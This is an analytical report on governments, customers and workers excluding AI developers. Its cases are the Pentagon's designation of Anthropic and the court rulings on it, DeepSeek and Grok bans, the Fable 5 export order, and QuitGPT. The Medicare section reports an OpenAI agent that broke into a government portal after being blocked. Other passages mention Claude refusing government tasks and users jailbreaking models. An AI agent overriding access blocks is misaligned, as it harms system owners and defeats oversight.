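Lin ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation, which the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires unless there is real urgency. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier. In that case, the Pentagon had listed Hesai, a Chinese technology company, as a Chinese military company, and the court held that Hesai was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before being listed.

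Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) describe in a note for the law firm Jones Walker, and made the protection against the two February orders permanent. But she rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had only suspended Claude temporarily.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

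The judges in Washington had seen the case differently from the start. On 8 April a panel of Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of military AI while the United States was at war with Iran. In their order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they wrote that a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the designation. MeriTalk, a news site for government technology, reported that, as a result, contractors could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

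At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which thinks the decision was wrong, explains the reasoning in detail in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

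The majority accepted that Anthropic could manipulate Claude. The government no longer claimed that the company could interfere with an installed model, but the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. They mentioned occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, including one in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had since resolved that problem. The judges also thought it relevant that the company had expressed concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy.

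Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" should mean something malicious, like the sabotage earlier in the same list. The majority disagreed, and the wording gives its reading some support, because Congress put "maliciously" in front of one item and left it out of the others. But every software supplier can change its own product, so the majority's definition may no longer exclude anybody. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would be a supply chain risk if it threatened to cut off a customer that did not pay. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, calls the ruling troubling for similar reasons.

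On procedure, the majority accepted that the matter was urgent because the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. It also noted that Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards and had not changed Hegseth's mind. Courts are understandably reluctant to tell a defence secretary at war that he could have waited a month. But the department had used Claude under the same restrictions since 2024 and gave itself 180 days to remove it, which looks more like a wish to avoid new dependence than an emergency.

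The judges agreed that Anthropic's speech was protected and that the designation had harmed the company. But they found "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation, concluding that Hegseth had acted because the negotiations had failed.

Henderson, whom the first President Bush had appointed, dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. (According to Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that it did, but that would have been a reason to join the majority, so the word "not" is probably missing.) Her objection is close to Lin's but goes further in that she applied the looser of the two definitions, which doesn't mention an adversary, and still thought Anthropic didn't meet it.

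### How both results can stand

The two courts ruled on different government actions, and neither had power over the other's case. Lin could not review the section 4713 designation, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing Trump's order or Hegseth's post.

| Measure | What it barred | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Any use of Anthropic's products by federal agencies | Lin's injunction stops agencies from carrying it out |
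| Hegseth's order of 27 February | All commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic | Unlawful, and the government concedes that he lacked the authority |
| Designation under section 3252 | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Cancelled by Lin |
| Designation under section 4713 | Anthropic's products in Defense Department procurement, including contractors' work for the department | In force |

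A defence contractor may therefore buy Claude for its own business but may not use it to perform a Pentagon contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that contractors will have to decide case by case whether administrative work counts as performing a contract, and some contracts may require them to find and report any use of Anthropic's products. Contractors also have to be careful with older advice. After the August ruling, one law firm wrote on Mondaq that the designation was no longer in effect, but this was true only of the designation under section 3252.

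The statutes explain why one designation failed in court and the other survived, but not why the courts disagreed about motive. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it was not a reason. They may have disagreed partly because Lin considered the designation together with two angry public posts and a boycott, while the majority had only a formal determination before it. But Hegseth made both determinations on 3 March, during the same quarrel, and it is hard to believe that he meant only one of them to punish speech.

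Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and the publicity around it probably both motivated the designation. Hegseth's ultimatum shows that he cared about the term, and Michael's memorandum shows that the publicity counted against the company. The constitutional question is whether Hegseth would have designated Anthropic if it had refused quietly, and neither court had direct evidence of that.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the majority's rule would give the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's.

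A think tank aligned with Trump filed in support of the Pentagon in November, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This argument is a little surprising because the government had described the case as vital to military readiness, though a case can matter a great deal to the parties without settling much law.

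Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks one is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but a dissent and a conflicting decision in California also improve Anthropic's chances. The court had not ruled on the petition when Morse wrote on 20 November. The government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit against the March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit decided, so a second appeals court may still have to consider the dispute.

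### Government use after the designation

Trump had said that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, but the orders included a temporary exemption. Hegseth required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful. The military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The D.C. Circuit majority thought the continued work with Anthropic was too limited to undermine Hegseth's judgement.

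It is not entirely clear how quickly the Pentagon stopped working with Anthropic. Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude soon after the designation. The government argued in Lin's court that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and Lin attributed this to her injunction. The 180-day period for removing Claude, counted from 5 March, ended on 1 September.

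Within weeks, other parts of the government wanted more from Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave some government partners access for defensive work. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to Lin, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were deploying it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while the department's lawyers defended the ban. On 17 April Amodei discussed further collaboration with senior White House officials. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that the whole government was handling it together.

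On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, alongside Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It did not commit the government to buy anything from Anthropic or end the designation. Still, Anthropic's inclusion in an agreement about responsible conduct suggests that the government was not treating it as an outcast, even though Trump had called it an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company" in February.

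On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. When asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks that Anthropic refused, which does not rule out other uses.

### Whether a supplier can be both essential and a threat

On 24 February, Hegseth's options were to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security, or to ban it as a danger. Lin thought that officials who considered both in the same week could not really have feared sabotage. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was demanding six more months of access to Claude while forbidding its contractors to use it.

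A supplier can be both dangerous and necessary, so the objection fails as a general principle. Congress banned Russian enriched uranium because depending on it was dangerous, but allowed waivers because American reactors still needed it. A supplier that nobody needs cannot do much harm by turning hostile. A phase-out does not prove that the fear is insincere either, since few buyers can replace an important supplier immediately.

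Whether the objection succeeds against the Pentagon depends on what officials were afraid of. If they feared that Anthropic would refuse to let them use Claude for a lawful mission, the two threats fit together quite well. Compulsion would have removed the restrictions, and a ban would have removed the dependence. It would also make sense that Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, when he told Amodei that "we are very close here", because a signed contract would have solved the problem. His explanation on CNBC in November was of this kind. He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which made it useless to companies that supply the military. (The restrictions that Anthropic defended in court were narrower than that.)

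The objection is much stronger if officials feared sabotage. Forcing a suspected saboteur to build software for the military would be reckless, and signing an agreement would not make the company trustworthy. Michael sent his encouraging email two days after describing Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". The government also told Lin that it worried about secretly altered models regardless of its rights under the contract. If so, it is hard to see what the negotiations could have achieved.

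Section 3252 required something close to sabotage, so these contradictions seriously weakened the government's case in California. They mattered less in Washington, where the majority asked only whether Anthropic was able to manipulate its product. Yet a supplier that openly refuses certain uses is not manipulating anything in the ordinary sense, and the Pentagon could have responded by buying from one of Hegseth's many other vendors. The government's best answer is that Claude might still have reached it inside contractors' products, so it needed a rule that covered contractors too. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this concern, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of excluded subcontractors.

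## Exclusion of AI developers by other governments, customers and workers

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic covers only the department's own procurement. Other governments have kept AI developers' products off official devices, shut developers out of national markets or blocked their access to American technology. Some customers and workers have also refused to deal with AI developers.

### Bans on DeepSeek

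DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model in January 2025 that it said could rival ChatGPT at a much lower cost. Under its privacy policy, the company stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China. Governments began restricting DeepSeek within weeks. The table draws mainly on a Reuters list in Insurance Journal (2026).

| Government | What it restricted | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
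| Italy | The app, nationwide, from January 2025 | Too little information about its use of personal data |
| Taiwan | Use by public-sector workers and at key infrastructure sites, from about the start of February 2025 | National security |
| Australia | All federal government devices, from February 2025 | Security |
| South Korea | Computers at several ministries and the police, from February 2025 | Security |
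| South Korea | New downloads of the app, nationwide, from mid-February to the end of April 2025 | Breaches of data protection rules |
| Czech Republic | All DeepSeek services in public administration, from July 2025 | Data security |
| Netherlands | Use by civil servants, announced by July 2025 | Policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes |

Australia's ban on DeepSeek was among the broadest for government devices. It forbade access, use and installation because DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable risk" to the government's technology, according to Silicon UK's *Australia Bans China’s DeepSeek On Government Devices*. South Korea's defence ministry and its unification ministry, which handles relations with North Korea, also banned DeepSeek, according to The News International's *What's going on with DeepSeek bans*. The United States had no federal ban in February 2025, but according to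 GZERO Media, New York, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia had banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices.

DeepSeek could address the privacy complaints. South Korea's data protection authority suspended downloads of its app after the company admitted neglecting some of the authority's rules, and downloads resumed once DeepSeek had changed its privacy policy. The Italian regulator that blocked DeepSeek had also blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, so it was not singling out a Chinese company.

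The security bans are different because they mostly rest on DeepSeek being Chinese. The Dutch government's reason would apply to any software from a country with an offensive cyber programme, whatever the company had done. DeepSeek cannot change its nationality, and most of the governments have set no date or condition for ending the bans. But a pariah is cast out for its conduct, and few of these governments accused DeepSeek of doing anything to them.

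The bans also cover less than they seem to. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run one without sending data to China. Microsoft forbids its employees to use the DeepSeek app but has offered a DeepSeek model to its cloud customers since January 2025. If DeepSeek were a pariah, Microsoft would presumably have worried that offering the model would hurt its reputation.

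### Zhipu on the Entity List

Also in January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, as it had done with Huawei in 2019. Zhipu is a Beijing company that trains large language models. The department said Zhipu's research helped modernise China's military, and the company replied that the decision had no factual basis.

The listing restricts what Zhipu can buy, unlike the DeepSeek bans, which restrict who can use a product. By default, the department refuses licences to supply Zhipu. The listing does not stop American companies from using Zhipu's models, several of which are free to download.

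The listing has no end date. It had been in force for a year when Zhipu raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. That month the company also released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. Zhipu might have grown faster with American chips, but the listing did not stop it from raising money or training new models.

### Grok in Southeast Asia

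Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because users of Musk's social network X were getting it to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, report that xAI first limited image generation to paying users. Regulators in both countries considered its safeguards inadequate. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day.

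The Philippines followed on 16 January but lifted its ban after five days, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Malaysia met the company's representatives on 21 January and restored access after a block of nearly two weeks. Its regulator said X had added safety measures but did not say which.

Indonesia lifted its ban on Grok after about three weeks. ContentAsia reported on 26 January that access had already returned, but the Indonesian ministry issued its statement only at the start of February, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). The ministry restored Grok "on a conditional basis" after X Corp promised specific improvements in writing, and said it would continue to check them.

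xAI probably lost few users to these blocks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok through the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and users could get round the block by changing a setting or using a virtual private network. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) found Grok still running in both countries. The company made its promises anyway, perhaps because larger regulators were watching. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 percent of X's qualifying worldwide revenue.

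Disapproval of Grok was widespread that month but did not extend to organisations that used it. On 12 January, two days after Indonesia's block, Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to GenAI.mil.

### The US order against Claude Fable 5

The most complete exclusion of an AI model so far came from its developer's own government. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to selected users. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

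Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order. The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic decided that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic therefore suspended the models itself, though the government had left it little choice.

The government feared that hostile users could get round Fable's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence as a narrow technique that had found a few minor, known software flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by every developer. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government had given it no written details to answer.

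In late June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to find and fix security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can bring back the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

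The episode lasted less than three weeks and carried little stigma. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic also agreed to give federal authorities its new models before release. The government asked the company to help write the rules, which governments do not usually ask of an outcast. Users abroad were alarmed mainly by how easily Washington had cut them off, and some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch".

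### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has also had a legal power to take a model off its market. The European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". A company that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

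The Commission would normally begin a case by requesting documents about how the company trained and tested the model. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is following the rules, the Commission may evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger from the most capable models that could spread across the EU. An independent scientific panel can prompt such an investigation by raising an alert. The company must give the evaluators access, which can include source code.

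The Commission may then order milder measures, such as additional safeguards. It may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, and if the company offers adequate commitments, it can make these binding and close the case. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent.

The Commission does not appear to have used this power on any model yet. Withdrawals will probably be rare, because a company can avoid one by agreeing to fix the problem, as X did in Indonesia. By contrast, the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic no hearing and got what it wanted on the first evening.

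### Australia and OpenAI

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself) broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending, and when the portal blocked its access to some information, it found a way to make the server follow its instructions. It read internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records.

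OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, during a review of its agents' behaviour, but told the Australian government only on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on emails and messages later released to parliament, says the company wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

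Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, calling it "obviously unacceptable". He had already told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor".

The Australian government set up a taskforce under the prime minister's department to review how it handles such incidents, and began a forensic investigation with help from its digital intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. Officials also considered referring the matter to the police, according to *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya.

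A Senate inquiry into AI and data centres asked Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to appear. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that its chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, wanted them to discuss what effective regulation should look like. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force of its own to prevent further attacks. The incident has strengthened the government's case for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

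The government does not appear to have stopped any contract with OpenAI or banned its products from official devices, even though OpenAI's agent had entered a government system without permission. By contrast, it banned DeepSeek from those devices in February 2025, within weeks of the app becoming popular, because of what DeepSeek might do with data.

The two companies could reasonably be treated differently. OpenAI did not intend the breach and reported it, though late, and banning ChatGPT from officials' laptops would not stop an agent running in California from attacking a website. Australia is also an American ally, and its ban on social media for teenagers had already strained relations with Washington. It is impossible to tell from one case how much each factor mattered, but OpenAI's conduct alone would not explain the milder response.

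### The QuitGPT boycott

Customers can exclude a company without any legal power. QuitGPT, a campaign that asks people to give up ChatGPT, began after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund supporting President Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported more than 17,000 early sign-ups.

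The campaign grew suddenly at the end of February 2026, when Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed and OpenAI agreed within hours to supply it. On 2 March Farrant (2026) reported that the organisers were claiming 1.5 million participants. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that they were claiming 2.5 million within days. By June the figure on the campaign's website was four million, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, and the organisers later claimed four and a half million.

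These totals include people who signed a pledge or shared a post about the boycott, so they do not measure how many people stopped using ChatGPT. Nobody outside the campaign can check how many of the people counted cancelled a subscription.

Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, has more useful data. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February were 295 percent higher than on the previous day. An organiser interviewed by psstpsst, in *Raving Against the Machine*, put the increase at almost 600 percent. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13 percent that Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, though use may normally fall at weekends. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States.

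Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose by 3 percent on the Monday, and its mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's. The boycott was visible in the American figures, but it was small compared with ChatGPT's total use. Even four and a half million people would be 0.5 percent of its 900 million weekly users.

Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, estimated what a much larger boycott would cost OpenAI. If ten million people left and 5 percent of them had been paying subscribers, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4 percent of the roughly $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026. People angry enough to leave may be more likely than the average user to have subscribed, but even if a quarter of them had, the loss would be only 2 percent.

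ChatGPT was losing ground to its rivals well before the boycott. Alberto cites figures showing that its share of the American market for chatbot apps fell from 69 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent a year later. A later drop in its share of visits that chatbots send to other websites is therefore weak evidence of QuitGPT's effect. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* reports gains for Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot, and its headline does not mention Claude, the chatbot boycotters had most obviously favoured.

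Leaving ChatGPT is easy for individuals. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 mostly tech-savvy users, found that many already used two or three chatbots for different tasks. Of the 45 who used Claude, 14 had switched to it from another service. Easy switching helps a boycott start, but it also makes it easy for users to return once news coverage fades.

The boycott may have influenced OpenAI more than one would expect from its numbers. In early March Altman admitted that the Pentagon deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI kept the contract but added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman was also facing criticism from his employees and much of the AI research community, so the boycott can explain only part of the change.

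### Refusing to work for AI developers

Employees have sometimes put much more pressure on AI developers than customers have. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, by which time many of the original protesters had presumably left or lost interest.

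After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days. The employees wanted to rescue the company's leadership rather than punish the company, but they showed how quickly a leading AI developer can give in when nearly its whole workforce is prepared to leave.

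Refusals on moral grounds have never had that kind of support. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, a writer on AI risk, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the careers charity 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from its job board. He thought the company had behaved recklessly and treated departing staff badly, for example by making them sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours continued to advertise jobs at OpenAI that it thought would help with safety or security, and told readers about its concerns about the company.

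The two sides disagreed about what a refusal would do. Arnold thought advertising the jobs gave OpenAI respectability it had not earned. But if careful people stay away, less careful people may take the jobs, which matters a lot if you think the company is dangerous. Tobacco companies don't pose this dilemma, because few people think conscientious employees make a cigarette factory much safer.

### The tobacco comparison

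Tobacco is the clearest case of governments agreeing to limit their dealings with a whole industry. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, in force since 2005, requires member states to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, to hold those meetings in public, and to refuse partnerships. The guidelines are based on the premise that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health.

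The rule leaves tobacco companies in the market, where they still sell trillions of cigarettes a year and remain very profitable. But they have lost a respectable place in making health policy, and in 2017 the UN Global Compact, a UN scheme for responsible businesses, also stopped admitting them.

AI developers are in nearly the opposite position to tobacco companies. Governments have banned some of their products from offices and markets but regularly ask the same companies for advice. Anthropic got its models back partly by agreeing to work with the US government on common industry standards, and an Australian senator invited Altman to discuss regulation in response to the Medicare breach. A rule like Article 5.3 of the WHO tobacco convention would have discouraged both the agreement and the invitation.

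The comparison with tobacco companies fails partly because cigarettes kill up to half of long-term users when used as intended, and governments don't need them to do their work. AI models don't harm most of their users in this way. Governments use the models, and officials rely on developers to explain how they work and sometimes to test them. Article 5.3 of the WHO tobacco convention has been hard to apply where a state depends on tobacco. China, for example, has joined the convention, but its government owns the world's largest cigarette maker.

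### The fossil fuel comparison

Since about 2011, students and campaigners have pressed universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in coal, oil and gas companies. Many financial economists think the sales themselves do little, for the same reason that Norway's oil fund did little harm to the companies it excluded. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) estimated that ethical divestment on the current scale changes the affected companies' cost of capital by less than 0.005 percentage points. It calculated that ethical investors would have to hold more than 80 percent of all investable wealth to raise that cost by one percentage point.

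Campaigners usually reply that divestment works through stigma. Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury made this argument in *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013), a University of Oxford report. They expected the direct effects to be small but thought that stigma could scare off customers, suppliers and recruits and make restrictive laws more likely. Such laws had followed nearly all the earlier divestment campaigns they reviewed, including those over tobacco and South Africa. That doesn't prove the campaigns caused the laws, since an industry disreputable enough to attract a campaign is also likely to attract legislation.

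There is some evidence that the fossil fuel divestment campaign affected public debate. Schifeling and Hoffman (2019), in *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, analysed about 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015. As the campaign spread, previously marginal but more moderate ideas, such as a carbon tax, received more attention. The study measured only newspaper coverage, so it doesn't show whether fossil fuel companies lost business or investment.

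AI developers may be more vulnerable to pressure from investors than oil companies are. An established oil company can pay for new wells from its sales, while AI developers have needed enormous amounts of outside money to train their models. If enough investors refused to fund them, developers would have to slow down. So far investors have been eager to invest. A funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, two months after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

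The two campaigns also ask people to do different things. Fossil fuel campaigners want the whole industry to shrink and can point to wind and solar power as replacements. Many who left ChatGPT in March switched to Claude, so their boycott moved customers from one leading AI developer to another.

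## Whether size and importance protect AI developers

Boycotters who moved from ChatGPT to Claude lost very little, because the two chatbots do much the same things. A government that has built a model into its intelligence systems may lose a good deal more by dropping it. Some people therefore think that leading AI developers are becoming too important to exclude. RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026), an opinion article, imagines a future in which banking, health care, transport and defence all depend on a few companies' models. Set out in steps, the argument is:

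1. Replacing a leading AI developer is expensive.
2. The expense falls on whoever excludes it.
3. Governments will not accept that expense.
4. So no government can exclude a leading AI developer.

The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic, so the conclusion is false as stated. But each premise could be partly true, and the expense might still delay an exclusion, narrow it or lead a government to reverse it.

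### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon relied heavily on Claude. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model approved for the department's classified networks, and for over a year Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them. Claude was also one of the models in Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir that organises intelligence for commanders. In *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, Manson and Eastland cite people familiar with the matter who said Claude had become central to American operations against Iran.

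To replace Claude at the Pentagon, engineers had to disconnect it from each piece of software that used it, and every replacement needed security approval. This was harder than installing a different model, which a source close to Palantir called "simple", according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

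Staff also had to relearn their work. People who use a model for months learn which requests it handles badly and which answers to check. Kahn worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, because staff would be watching for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. She described the Pentagon's Claude as closer to a chatbot than an agent that acts on its own. An agent that ran whole processes would presumably be harder to remove.

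Anthropic's rivals were ready to replace it at the Pentagon. The department signed a new agreement with OpenAI that covered classified networks, as well as contracts with Google and xAI. By June it was testing all three companies' models as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago". Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of a BBC report, contradicts him about Maven. Former officials and contractors told the BBC that the Pentagon was using Claude widely, including through Maven, until a week before announcing in October that it had stopped. Michael had an interest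 in making the change sound easy. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, but the Pentagon missed its own deadline at the end of August, and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* confirms the October announcement.

The whole removal took a little over seven months, in wartime, and no serious failure has become public. That is far quicker than replacing Huawei's equipment in rural phone networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael also claimed military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster. But one official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He blamed restrictions on the Pentagon's platform, which stopped him from building agents or connecting a model to his inbox. Those restrictions would have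 slowed Claude down too.

### How long a lead lasts

Michael thought the Pentagon's real mistake was depending on a single model, whoever made it, because the best one changes every month or so. He was exaggerating a little, but leads have become short. OpenAI's GPT-4 had no clear equal for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and few models since have led for nearly as long.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A government that lost access to every closed model could therefore be using something comparable within a year, which is far less time than it takes to open a new rare-earth mine.

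These estimates come from benchmarks, which don't measure everything a buyer needs. A model can match Claude on a set of mathematics problems and still be worse at summarising drone footage, and a company with an excellent model may not have enough chips to serve another company's customers. Even so, replacing a leading developer means months of work and some lost quality, so the premise that replacement is difficult is true only in that limited sense.

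### Who bears the cost

The person who orders an exclusion seldom carries it out. Hegseth decided to exclude Claude, but intelligence analysts and Palantir's engineers had to adapt, and military contractors had to check their own systems. Anthropic's rivals gained business.

The ban also hurt parts of the government that had no quarrel with Anthropic. In early September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "we trust Anthropic", and Michael responded the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. A department that wants to use the best model has reason to resist another department's ban, but may not be able to lift it.

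A sender can also reduce the cost by narrowing the exclusion. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic CEO says Pentagon ban less harsh than Hegseth had threatened* reports that the designation was narrower than Hegseth's original order, so Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could continue to offer Claude to everybody except the Department of Defense. The oil price cap on Russia worked on the same principle. A supplier's importance may therefore protect most, but not all, of its business.

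The Pentagon accepted the loss of a particular model during a war because it thought control over how it used a model mattered more. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 also shut American customers out of a product they were paying for. But that order lasted less than three weeks, so it is weak evidence that a government would tolerate a general ban for long.

### Anthropic's revenue after the designation

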